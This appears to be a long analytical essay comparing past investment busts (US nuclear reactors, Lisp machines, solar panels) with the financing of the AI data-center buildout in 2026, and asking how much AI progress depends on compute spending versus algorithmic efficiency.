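American utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. After 1978 they ordered none for about three decades. They cancelled about half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered since the 1950s, including every one ordered after 1973.

Slower growth in demand for electricity explains the collapse in reactor orders better than the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which happened in March 1979, after orders had already collapsed. Demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, enough to nearly double it in ten years. After the oil shock of 1973 it grew by roughly 2.5% a year, which adds only 28% in ten years. A utility planning ten years ahead would have needed about 70% less new capacity. Interest rates also rose, which is especially expensive for a plant that takes ten years to build and earns nothing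 until it opens.

Construction costs were rising too. The best-known figures, which exclude interest and are in 2010 dollars, come from *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016). American reactors begun in about 1967 cost $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun by 1972 cost $1,800 to $2,500. Many of the plants still under construction at the time of the accident ended up costing $3,000 to $6,000.

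The bust can't have started the rise in reactor costs, because utilities' cost estimates had been climbing since the late 1960s, when they were still ordering more reactors. Regulators changed safety rules while plants were half built, so builders had to redo finished work. Dozens of utilities ordered plants that differed from one another, and manufacturers moved on to much larger reactors before they had much experience with small ones. The bust may have raised costs further, since utilities were still spending money on reactors begun in 1972 long after 1975. Delays also added to costs when utilities no longer needed the power soon.

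Use of nuclear power, by contrast, kept growing for 25 years after orders collapsed, so output alone would have shown no sign of trouble. American reactors generated about 173 billion kilowatt-hours in 1975 and 577 billion in 1990, as plants ordered before the bust came into service. By 2000 output had reached 754 billion, although the country had fewer reactors than in 1990. Operators had learned to refuel and repair them faster, so they ran for more of the year.

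Other countries, including France, Japan and South Korea, kept building nuclear plants. France decided on a large nuclear program in 1974 and was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors by 1990. World nuclear output therefore rose until the mid-2000s, even though construction starts fell from about 40 reactors a year in the mid-1970s to only a handful a year in the 1990s.

Building more reactors didn't reliably make them cheaper. In France, one state-owned utility ordered long series of similar plants, yet costs per kilowatt rose, though economists dispute by how much. Lovering and colleagues found that South Korean costs fell by about half from the country's first reactors to its later ones. That finding, if correct, means rising costs were not inevitable, but critics reply that the figures come from the industry and lack an independent audit. If the figures are wrong,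 it is hard to find any country where experience made reactors much cheaper during this period.

The long pause in construction may also have raised costs. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. By then the United States had lost many of the suppliers and experienced workers it had in the 1970s, which fits the idea that useful experience fades. But Vogtle also used a new design, and builders started work before it was complete, so the effect of lost experience is difficult to separate from the effect of the design problems.

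US nuclear power stalled in construction and unit cost, but the stall took a long time to affect use. The bust ended any chance that American builders would learn to cut costs through repetition, though their costs had not been falling before it either.

### AI after the Lisp machine

AI has had a bust before. In the early 1980s most American AI researchers wrote programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Several companies, led by Symbolics, sold computers designed to run it quickly. Many of their customers were building expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow job such as checking a computer order.

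A Lisp machine typically cost between $50,000 and $100,000. General-purpose chips improved so quickly that by 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money. Few people still needed special chips, and the market collapsed. One maker, Lisp Machines Inc., went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. The industry had sold about 7,000 machines by the late 1980s. At $70,000 each, that comes to about half a billion dollars, which is tiny compared with what telecom companies spent on fiber.

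Government funding shrank for a different reason. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had started its Strategic Computing program in 1983. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems were mostly clever programming with little future, and he cut their funding heavily. The program survived, but more of its money went to faster computers and less to AI. In their book on the program, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman estimate that it cost about $1 billion over ten years. Japan spent about $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for logical reasoning, and ended it in 1992 without commercial success.

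Several developments suggest that AI research slowed seriously. Expert systems never became the general reasoning programs that their supporters had promised. Companies closed their AI departments, and some researchers began to describe their work as something other than AI. Researchers also had trouble raising money for neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, for much of the 1990s.

The slowdown also seems to have been mostly in one approach. Researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. IBM developed statistical methods for translation and speech recognition, and DARPA continued to fund speech research. The chess program Deep Thought was beating grandmasters by 1988. Its creators then moved from Carnegie Mellon University to IBM, where they built Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion in 1997. In Germany, researchers built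 cars that could drive themselves on motorways for long stretches.

The computing power used to train leading AI systems grew about 1.4-fold a year before deep learning, the approach behind today's models, and has grown about fourfold a year since, according to a Deutsche Bank history of AI that 张 summarizes in *人工智能70年*. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, so a researcher with a constant budget could have kept up with it just by buying a new computer every few years. Because it is a rough average over several decades, growth could still have been weak for a period in the late 1980s.

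Growth is much faster now. At 1.4-fold a year, computing power grows about 29-fold in a decade, while at fourfold a year it grows about a million-fold, much too fast for better chips alone to explain. The researchers of 1990 lost some of their funding, but buyers of ordinary computers were still paying for better hardware. Much of the growth since then has come from AI developers spending more, so a bust today would interrupt growth in computing power, which the Lisp machine bust hardly affected.

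Whether the bust helped or harmed AI in the long run is hard to tell. By taking money from expert systems, it may have moved researchers sooner to statistical methods, which turned out to matter much more. But some good work surely ended when its funding did, and there is rarely a record of what abandoned projects would have found. The bust probably slowed companies and one school of research, but slowed the field as a whole much less.

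### Solar panels after the glut

Most solar panels contain cells made from purified silicon. In the mid-2000s, subsidies in Germany and Spain increased demand faster than suppliers could purify it, and the price of silicon for immediate delivery passed $400 a kilogram in 2008. Companies rushed to build silicon plants and panel factories. Then Spain limited its subsidies, and its installations fell from more than 2.5 gigawatts in 2008 to almost nothing in 2009. Demand from Germany, Italy and other countries made up for the loss for a while, but companies kept building factories. By 2012 the world could make roughly 60 gigawatts of panels a year but was installing only about 30.

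Solar panel prices fell from about $4 a watt in 2008 to less than $1 by the end of 2012, and many companies could not survive the drop. Solyndra, an American company with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, went bankrupt in 2011. The German company Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, followed in 2012, as did the main subsidiary of China's Suntech in 2013. The research firm Solarbuzz estimated that spending on equipment for solar factories fell from about $13 billion in 2011 to about $2 billion in 2013. By that measure, the solar industry's capex bust was deeper than American telecom's.

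However, panel production hardly paused. The world installed about 7 gigawatts in 2008, about 30 in both 2011 and 2012, and nearly 40 in 2013. Companies had so many factories that they could increase output without building more. Because output never fell, solar is a poor test of how a drop in production affects costs.

Under Wright's law, costs should have kept falling, and they did. Cumulative installations rose from about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2008 to about 100 at the end of 2012, or 2.7 doublings. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, a $4 panel should have cost about $2.20 by 2012, but the actual price was less than half that.

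Cheaper silicon accounts for part of the gap. By late 2012 a kilogram cost less than $20. If a panel needs 7 grams of silicon per watt, the silicon would have cost $2.80 a watt at the 2008 peak price and 14 cents at the 2012 price. Most manufacturers had bought on long contracts well below the peak, so the true saving was smaller. Manufacturers were also selling at a loss, which pushed prices below what panels cost to make. Prices then fell slowly for a few years while costs fell to match. Selling at a loss can't explain a decline that lasted this long, because prices never returned to their old level, and by 2020 a watt cost roughly 20 to 25 cents.

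In 1999, researchers at the University of New South Wales set a record for silicon solar cells by turning about 25% of sunlight into electricity. The record stood until 2014, through both the boom and the bust, while the cost of an ordinary panel fell by more than four-fifths. Manufacturers were learning to make existing designs cheaply, and they gradually brought better laboratory designs into their factories.

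Money and demand moved to other countries. Chinese banks, many of them state-owned, kept lending to the country's panel makers. China introduced a national subsidy for solar power in 2011 and Japan a generous one in 2012, and the two countries installed roughly half of the world's new panels in 2013. The South Korean group Hanwha bought Q-Cells out of bankruptcy and kept its engineers, who continued their research. The company became one of the first to mass-produce a more efficient type of cell.

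The glut closed off some alternatives. Solyndra and several other companies had designed panels that used little or no silicon, which made sense when silicon was scarce. Cheap silicon ruined most of them before they could show what their designs would cost at large scale. Conventional panels became so cheap that the loss probably mattered little, but a better technology may have been among the failures.

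### What separates survival from stall

| | US nuclear power | AI after 1987 | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fell | Reactor orders, from about 40 in 1973 to 4 in 1975 | Lisp machine sales and public money for expert systems | Spending on factory equipment, by over four-fifths from 2011 to 2013 |
| Unit cost before | Rising | Falling, for computing | Falling over the long run |
| Unit cost after | Still rising | Still falling, for computing | Still falling |
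| Who carried on | France, Japan, South Korea | IBM, AT&T, European laboratories, DARPA in other fields | China, Japan, South Korea |
| World production | New construction fell after the mid-1970s | Output of ordinary computers kept growing | Level in 2012, then growing |
| Role of the bust | Ended construction, but did not start the rise in costs | Moved research from one approach to others | Removed companies, but did not stop cost decline |

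In all three cases, the trend in unit cost before the bust was the best guide to the trend afterwards. Forecasters can use this because they can check the earlier trend in advance. The pattern also suggests that busts more often reveal existing problems with a trend than reverse it.

Foreign production helps a domestic industry only if that industry can use what foreign producers learn. Solar manufacturers in different countries bought similar machines, often from the same suppliers, so a Chinese factory could build on what a German one had learned. American reactor builders gained much less from French experience, because a large part of a reactor's cost is construction labor, site work and meeting national safety rules, none of which is easy to import.

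The size of each unit also affects how quickly an industry can learn. A typical solar panel in 2012 produced about 250 watts, so that year's installations came to about 120 million panels. A manufacturer could change one step in the process and see the result within weeks. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in their best year, and each took about a decade to build. Even a well-run nuclear industry would have had few chances to learn from its mistakes before the money ran out.

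Buyers also have to respond to lower prices. Cheap panels made solar power worthwhile in countries that had never considered it, which helped use the spare factory capacity. Nuclear companies had no cheaper reactor to offer when demand for electricity slowed. Fiber fell between the two, because long-distance capacity became cheap but slow home connections limited how much of it people could use.

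Technologies can also depend on progress that another industry pays for. AI in the 1990s used ordinary computer chips, and optical networks benefited from better chips after 2000. Such a technology can survive a long shortage of its own funding, but it loses that protection once its industry becomes the main buyer of the equipment it needs.

Railways fail several of these conditions. New track in Britain hardly became cheaper, and much of its cost was local, yet traffic grew for decades. American nuclear output also grew for decades after orders collapsed. The conditions seem to explain whether new equipment gets cheaper after a bust, but growth in use depends more on how long the existing equipment lasts and how much more its owners can get out of it.

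Three cases can't show which condition matters most. Solar panels were small, easy to trade and already getting cheaper, and any one of these might have been enough. The counting studies could help separate these conditions. Gildea's figures imply about 150 busts, and a record of unit cost and output for the ten years before and after each one would be far more informative than another measure of how much shareholders lost.

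## How AI building is paid for, and where a cut would fall

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which collected them from the companies' results. Microsoft's quarterly figure is approximate because it is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

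| Company | Capex, third quarter 2026 ($ billion) | Change in a year | Guidance for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | about +30% | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 |
| All four | over 210 | +84% | 720–740 |

Not all of this is for AI. About $28 billion of Amazon's spending, for example, went to businesses other than AWS, its cloud division.

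The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves $205 to $225 billion for the last quarter, about what they spent in the third. Their combined guidance fell slightly in October because Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion. Microsoft blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late, so the reduction is not a sign of weaker demand.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them. But Amazon and Alphabet made their statements in October, before the worst of the sell-off, and neither gave a number, so either could cut tens of billions of dollars from its plans without contradicting what it said.

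### Less cash to fall back on

Until recently these four companies could pay for data centers from the cash their businesses generated. Their combined free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capex, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier.

Share buybacks used to provide another cushion, since a company short of cash can stop buying its own shares before it cancels a building. The same four companies and Oracle now have very little left to cut, as their buybacks fell from $48 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026).

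Of the four, Meta looks most likely to cut first. Meta (2026) reported that its operating income fell by 37% in the third quarter, although revenue rose by 26%. Operating income would have risen without a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement, but Meta still has to pay the settlement, and its capex came to 54% of its revenue. It has agreed to pay American states up to $18.6 billion, mostly over ten years, and is appealing a separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, according to Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026). It also plans to raise cash by selling a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

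Meta also earns less directly from its AI equipment. Advertising brought in 98% of its revenue in the first quarter, according to Meta's filing. AI may well improve the advertising, but Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft can also rent their servers to customers.

### What the full buildout would cost

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. This is five times the estimated cost of a 200-megawatt campus. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the smaller campus's power, which leaves enough for roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips at about $4 million each. With networking and other equipment, the computing hardware costs $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and the power connection $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion.

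A condition in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives the yearly revenue such a campus would need:

AI revenue ≥ capex/*L* + running costs + *rK*

*L* is the number of years the equipment lasts, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the return that lenders and shareholders require. A one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, of which $28 billion is hardware. If the hardware lasts six years, as Alphabet assumes for its servers, it costs $4.7 billion a year. The other $13 billion adds $0.65 billion a year if it lasts 20 years, and an 8% return on the $41 billion adds $3.3 billion. The campus therefore has to earn about $8.6 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff.

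Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American companies will complete 183 gigawatts of such capacity by 2032 and will have started on another 118. That would cost $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He compared this with earlier American booms on the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question*. The table takes the figures from 许's Chinese account of the podcast, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

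| American boom | Average yearly investment (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63 |
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.2 |
| Interstate highways, 1950s | 1.1 |
| Telecom and internet | 1.1 |
| Canals | 0.66 |
| Electrification | 0.5 |

The comparison is rough. The railroad figure leaves out locomotives and cars, and in some years railroad investment passed 4% of GDP. In Britain, railway investment reached 7.3% at the height of the railway mania. Faster economic growth would lower the AI figure, but only to about 3% even if the economy grew 4% a year after inflation.

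The main weakness is comparing a boom that is still mostly planned with booms that already happened. The projection also depends on spending continuing to rise. Van Nieuwerburgh puts capex by the four companies and Oracle at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026. If they held it at $800 billion a year through 2032, they would spend about $6 trillion from 2025 through 2032, less than 60% of the projected total, and others would have to pay for the rest. Some of the $6 trillion would also go to other countries.

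### Borrowing through leases and joint ventures

The five companies increasingly rely on others to pay for their data centers. In 2026 their capex is on course to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. They have responded by leasing more of their data centers from developers and joint ventures, which borrow from banks, bond investors and private-credit funds. Private-credit funds lend money from investors such as insurers and pension funds, which can wait many years for repayment.

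According to 虎嗅网, the five companies have signed $831 billion of leases that are not yet on their balance sheets. By Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count, investors hold about $1.4 trillion of debt from structures of this kind, and banks hold roughly half of it. The structures often carry much more debt than the technology companies do. If a project has borrowed 90% of its value and that value falls by 10%, its owners lose their entire stake and the lenders bear any further loss.

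Hyperion, a campus that Meta is developing in Louisiana, is one example. Meta first planned to own it outright, but in October 2025 it moved the land and unfinished construction into a joint venture (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, took 80% of the venture and paid in about $7 billion in cash. Meta kept 20% and took out about $3 billion.

The venture is spending about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections, not including chips. Beignet, a company created for the deal, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to PIMCO and other investors. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025).

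Meta manages the construction and carries much of its risk. According to *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23 that draws on an S&P credit rating, Meta pays any costs beyond 105% of the budget and must pay full rent from June 2029 even if the campus is late, in return for later credits.

The first leases last four years and commit Meta to $12.31 billion in all, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. Bisnow notes that leases on large data centers normally run for at least ten years. With only a four-year commitment, lenders would have worried that Meta might leave long before the debt was repaid.

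To reassure them, Meta guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years. The guarantee starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If it stood at $25 billion when Meta left and the campus was then worth $15 billion, Meta would owe the venture $10 billion. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

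In March 2026 Meta's balance sheet showed Hyperion as an investment of $2.37 billion, while a note to the accounts put the most Meta could lose at $45.99 billion. Accounting rules allow this because neither renewing the leases nor paying out on the guarantee is likely enough for Meta to record it as a debt. Meta could avoid both by leaving if the campus had kept its value, so Van Nieuwerburgh slightly overstates the problem in calling this a "probability vacuum" where one of the two must happen. Still, Meta's auditor, EY, marked the decision to keep the venture off the balance sheet as an especially difficult judgment, though it accepted it, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

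Meta could save little on Hyperion if it had to cut spending. It can't leave before 2033 without breaking its first leases, and it would most want to leave when demand for data centers was weak. The campus would then be worth less, so Meta would owe more under the guarantee.

### The market fall of 2026 as a partial test

The fall in AI shares between October and December 2026 tested whether frightened investors would make companies build less. Companies that depend on borrowing came under pressure first. Shares in CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, fell by 23.6% in one week in October, and some data-center companies' bonds traded at prices that implied a serious risk of default, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). SB Energy, part of the SoftBank group, and the Australian company Firmus Grid postponed or shelved plans to go public.

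When a company's bonds fall in price, new borrowing costs it more. If a five-year bond that pays 9% interest drops to 80 cents on the dollar, a buyer earns about 15% a year, and the company would have to offer new lenders something similar. Before the fall, interest rates on loans secured by AI chips had come down from 15% to 5.9%, according to 虎嗅网.

A return to 15% interest would hurt borrowers less than it sounds. Lenders want their money back quickly because chips age quickly, so most of what a borrower pays is principal rather than interest. On a $100 million loan repaid over five years, the yearly payment would rise 26%, from $23.7 million to $29.8 million. A neocloud with eager customers might be able to pass that increase on, but one that couldn't borrow at all couldn't buy the chips.

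Chip shares also fell, although Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year. Some of the bad news was specific to Nvidia. Its shares fell almost 8% on December 4 after a report that it would probably be late with a regulatory filing, while American regulators were looking into its accounting (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*).

The news about OpenAI that week was more worrying for anyone building data centers. At the end of November its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, and it had expected nearly 20% more. Revenue at that rate would cover the yearly capital cost of fewer than six one-gigawatt campuses. OpenAI had also lowered the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion. Shares in CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI, fell by 12% on December 4. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by 4% the same day, so investors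 had not turned against every AI developer.

Data-center developers were already cancelling projects before the sell-off, so it can't have caused those cancellations. In the third quarter, the number of cancelled projects doubled and about $64 billion of planned investment stopped, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). If the $64 billion includes chips, it would have paid for about 1.6 gigawatts, less than 1% of the capacity Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032.

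Many projects stop for reasons other than money. Local opposition caused $130 billion of projects to be cancelled or delayed in the first quarter, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. 정 reports that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused by October, and blames power shortages and permits as well as the cost of finance.

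It is still unclear whether buyers have also cut their chip orders. The bad news of early December was about revenue, fundraising and accounts, and did not include a large cancelled order. But companies rarely announce such cuts when they make them, and the four largest buyers will not report their fourth-quarter spending until early 2027. So far, the test suggests that a sharp fall in share prices can cut off credit to weaker companies within weeks without forcing the strongest to change their plans as quickly.

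### How quickly companies could cut

Contracts would slow any cut. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capex for the year. It had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Meta had $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to Rijo.

These totals cover many years, so they make the companies look more committed than they are. Of the $237.67 billion in non-cancelable contracts in Meta's March 2026 accounts, only $47.65 billion fell due in 2027, about a third of what Meta expects to spend on capex in 2026. Meta has signed many more contracts since then, so the figure for 2027 is probably higher now, but the contracts it had signed by March would have left it free to cut spending deeply that year.

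Much of Meta's promised spending is rent for other companies' computing power, which is a running cost rather than capex. If Meta ran short of money, it might have to keep paying neoclouds while it cut its own building. A neocloud with a firm contract from Meta could therefore be safer than one that depends on a developer with less cash. Meta has also promised to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity from one cloud provider if the provider can't sell it to others. Like the Hyperion guarantee, this promise costs Meta most in a weak market.

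Neoclouds can fail to deliver even when their customers have money. Anthropic may be able to end a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British company, if Nscale can't finance a data center in West Virginia or misses its deadline, according to 정. Anthropic would then keep its money but have to find the computing power elsewhere.

A cut could also lead to further cuts, because cloud companies own shares in the AI developers that rent their servers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how money invested in a developer returns to the investor as cloud revenue. Suppose Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which spends $8 billion of it on Microsoft's servers. If Microsoft stops investing, it saves $10 billion but loses $8 billion of revenue, which makes its remaining data centers look like a worse investment.

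### Three sizes of cut

The scenarios below cover the four largest companies' capex in 2027. They start from $730 billion in 2026, the middle of the companies' guidance, and the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects for 2027. They describe what a cut of each size would involve, not how likely it is.

| Scenario | Capex in 2027 ($ billion) | Change from 2026 | Average quarter compared with the third quarter of 2026 |
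|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in October 2026 | 1,000 | +37% | +19% |
| Slower growth | 840 | +15% | 0% |
| Flat | 730 | 0% | −13% |
| Halving | 365 | −50% | −57% |

Spending rose so fast during 2026 that the yearly figures are misleading. If the companies kept spending $210 billion a quarter, capex would be 15% higher in 2027 than in 2026. To keep yearly spending flat, they would have to cut that rate by 13%.

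If growth slowed, the companies that borrow would cut first. Neoclouds would buy fewer chips, and developers would drop sites that had no tenant. Some executives already expect the hundreds of neoclouds to shrink to between seven and ten, according to 정. The four largest companies could maintain their current spending and sign fewer new leases, which would barely change their capex. New sites are the easiest spending to stop because a company that hasn't started building loses little by waiting. Research and customer service could keep growing, but more slowly than planned.

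Flat capex would require cuts from the largest companies, and Meta would probably be among the first to make them. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking and 35% on data centers. If all four companies had that mix and finished the buildings they had started, their server purchases would have to fall by about 20% from the late-2026 rate. If server prices kept rising, the number of servers they bought would fall further.

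Companies could spend less on serving customers by limiting the products that lose money. Meta says its personal agent, Muse, takes a lot of computing power to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that didn't happen, Meta could restrict free use or raise prices within weeks. The largest companies would probably protect their research from cuts, because they would lose customers later if they fell behind.

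Halving their spending would take the four companies back to roughly what they spent in 2025. None of them could do this just by cancelling new sites. Even if all four stopped spending on data-center buildings, they would still have to buy a third fewer servers than in late 2026. If they finished their buildings, they would have to buy almost 90% fewer. They would need to renegotiate contracts with chip makers, and their suppliers would suffer badly.

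Such a collapse would also be unusually fast. American telecom capex fell by only 6% in the first year of its bust, partly because of contracts, and took three years to fall by half. If AI capex halved over two or three years, companies would have much more time to let contracts expire.

AI developers that rely on outside investors would come under the most pressure in a halving, and their research would be at risk. They can move many of their chips between research and serving customers, often without signing a new contract. A developer that is short of cash and has customers waiting can earn money at once by serving them with chips it was using for experiments, but this could slow the development of its next model. Alphabet or Microsoft could wait longer before making that choice.

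Installed capacity might still grow after a cut. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta recorded $5.7 billion of depreciation, the accounting estimate of how much value its equipment lost as it aged. Half of its planned 2026 capex would be about $17.5 billion a quarter, three times as much, so by the stock and flow rule Meta would still be adding equipment faster than it wore out. The margin is smaller than these figures suggest, because Meta had another $61 billion of construction in progress that had not begun to depreciate. It would be smaller still if chips lose their usefulness sooner than accountants assume.

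## How much of AI progress is bought with computing power

A spending cut slows AI's improvement only to the extent that the improvement depends on the computing power the money buys. Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power, or by finding methods that get more out of the same amount. Researchers call the second route algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. A bust would clearly interrupt the first route, but how far the second could continue alone is disputed.

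### Where the extra computing power comes from

Researchers measure the computing power behind a model in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. If chips never sat idle, the total for a training run would be

operations = money spent on chips × speed per dollar × running time

For leading models, this total grows about fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a rate of 4.1-fold for a broader group of notable models. Chip speed per dollar improves by only about 1.3-fold a year, according to data from the research group Epoch AI cited in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). More spending and longer runs must account for the rest. The table divides the fivefold growth among these three factors, assuming that runs lengthen by 20% a year. The shares are calculated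 from logarithms because the factors multiply.

| Source of growth | Yearly increase | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More money spent on chips | 3.2-fold | 72% |
| Better chips per dollar | 1.3-fold | 16% |
| Longer runs (assumed) | 1.2-fold | 11% |

A different assumption about run length would change the first and last rows but not the chips' share. Longer runs are the least sustainable source of growth in computing power, because a developer that trains one model for a year has to release a model built with year-old methods.

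Company budgets suggest similar growth in computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A budget that quadruples while chips improve 1.3-fold buys 5.2 times as much computing power. But these budgets also pay for serving customers, so this result is only roughly comparable with the fivefold figure.

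If a developer's yearly spending on computing power stopped growing and its training runs stayed the same length, the computing power it could use would still grow 1.3-fold each year. After three years it would have 2.2 times as much as at the start, compared with 125 times as much at the current rate of fivefold growth a year. A fivefold increase, which now takes one year, would take about six.

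Holding chip purchases flat would have a slower effect, because the old chips keep working. Epoch AI found that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is what happens when purchases double and chips improve 1.3-fold. If purchases then stayed flat and nobody scrapped any chips, capacity would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, eventually slowing to 1.3-fold a year. Scrapping chips would lower all of these figures.

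The two growth rates also suggest that the largest training runs can't outgrow total capacity indefinitely, even without a bust. If the runs grow fivefold while capacity grows 2.6-fold, they must keep taking a bigger share of the chips or running for longer. The rates cover different periods, so the actual gap may be smaller.

### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers compare two methods by measuring how much computing power each needs to reach the same result. If the old method takes 10 million operations and the new one takes 2 million, the gain is fivefold. A model's "effective compute" is its actual computing power multiplied by this gain.

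Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes two ways to estimate how fast the gain grows. The simpler one is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and see how the computing power they needed fell over time. This can give absurd answers when there are few models at each level. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computing power. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

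The other way is to fit one equation to many models, with performance depending on computing power and release date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 and found a threefold gain a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Their equation assumed that every developer had equally good methods on any given date, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

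Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* used the simpler approach and found a median of 16-fold, with a weighted average several times larger. It had to leave out many private models because only their developers know how much computing power they used. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less computing power, so including it would have made that part of the trend less steep.

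Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting the further training that developers do after the first long run. He puts an 80% chance on the true rate being between twofold and 50-fold, and admits that he might guess differently on another day. At tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should have been about a million times more efficient. That is hard to believe, because the two designs don't seem different enough to explain such a large gain.

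### Whether better methods need scale

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, offer one solution to the puzzle. They took small language models, swapped out modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, which processes a whole passage at once. Together the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

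They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 computing budgets implies a 352-fold advantage. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting how they divided computing power between larger models and more data, a mistake that also wasted a larger share of computing power at larger scales. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the two changes whose value grows with scale.

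If that is right, the usual estimates count gains from computing power as gains from better methods. If a developer keeps the same type of transformer for years and only increases the computing power used to train it, its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer. The 63% assumes that computing power grows 4.1-fold a year. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, the same relationship gives only about 10%.

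The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and the 2023 budgets were over 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI, writing about the same research, quotes a total gain of more than 20,000-fold for a budget less than eight times larger than those of 2023, so the answer seems very sensitive to the fitted curves. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers but very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might close some of the gap.

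A smaller experiment, reported in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. It tested two groups of improvements on small models of two sizes. Those expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. A researcher with few chips might well have discarded the second group. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small tests but not in large ones.

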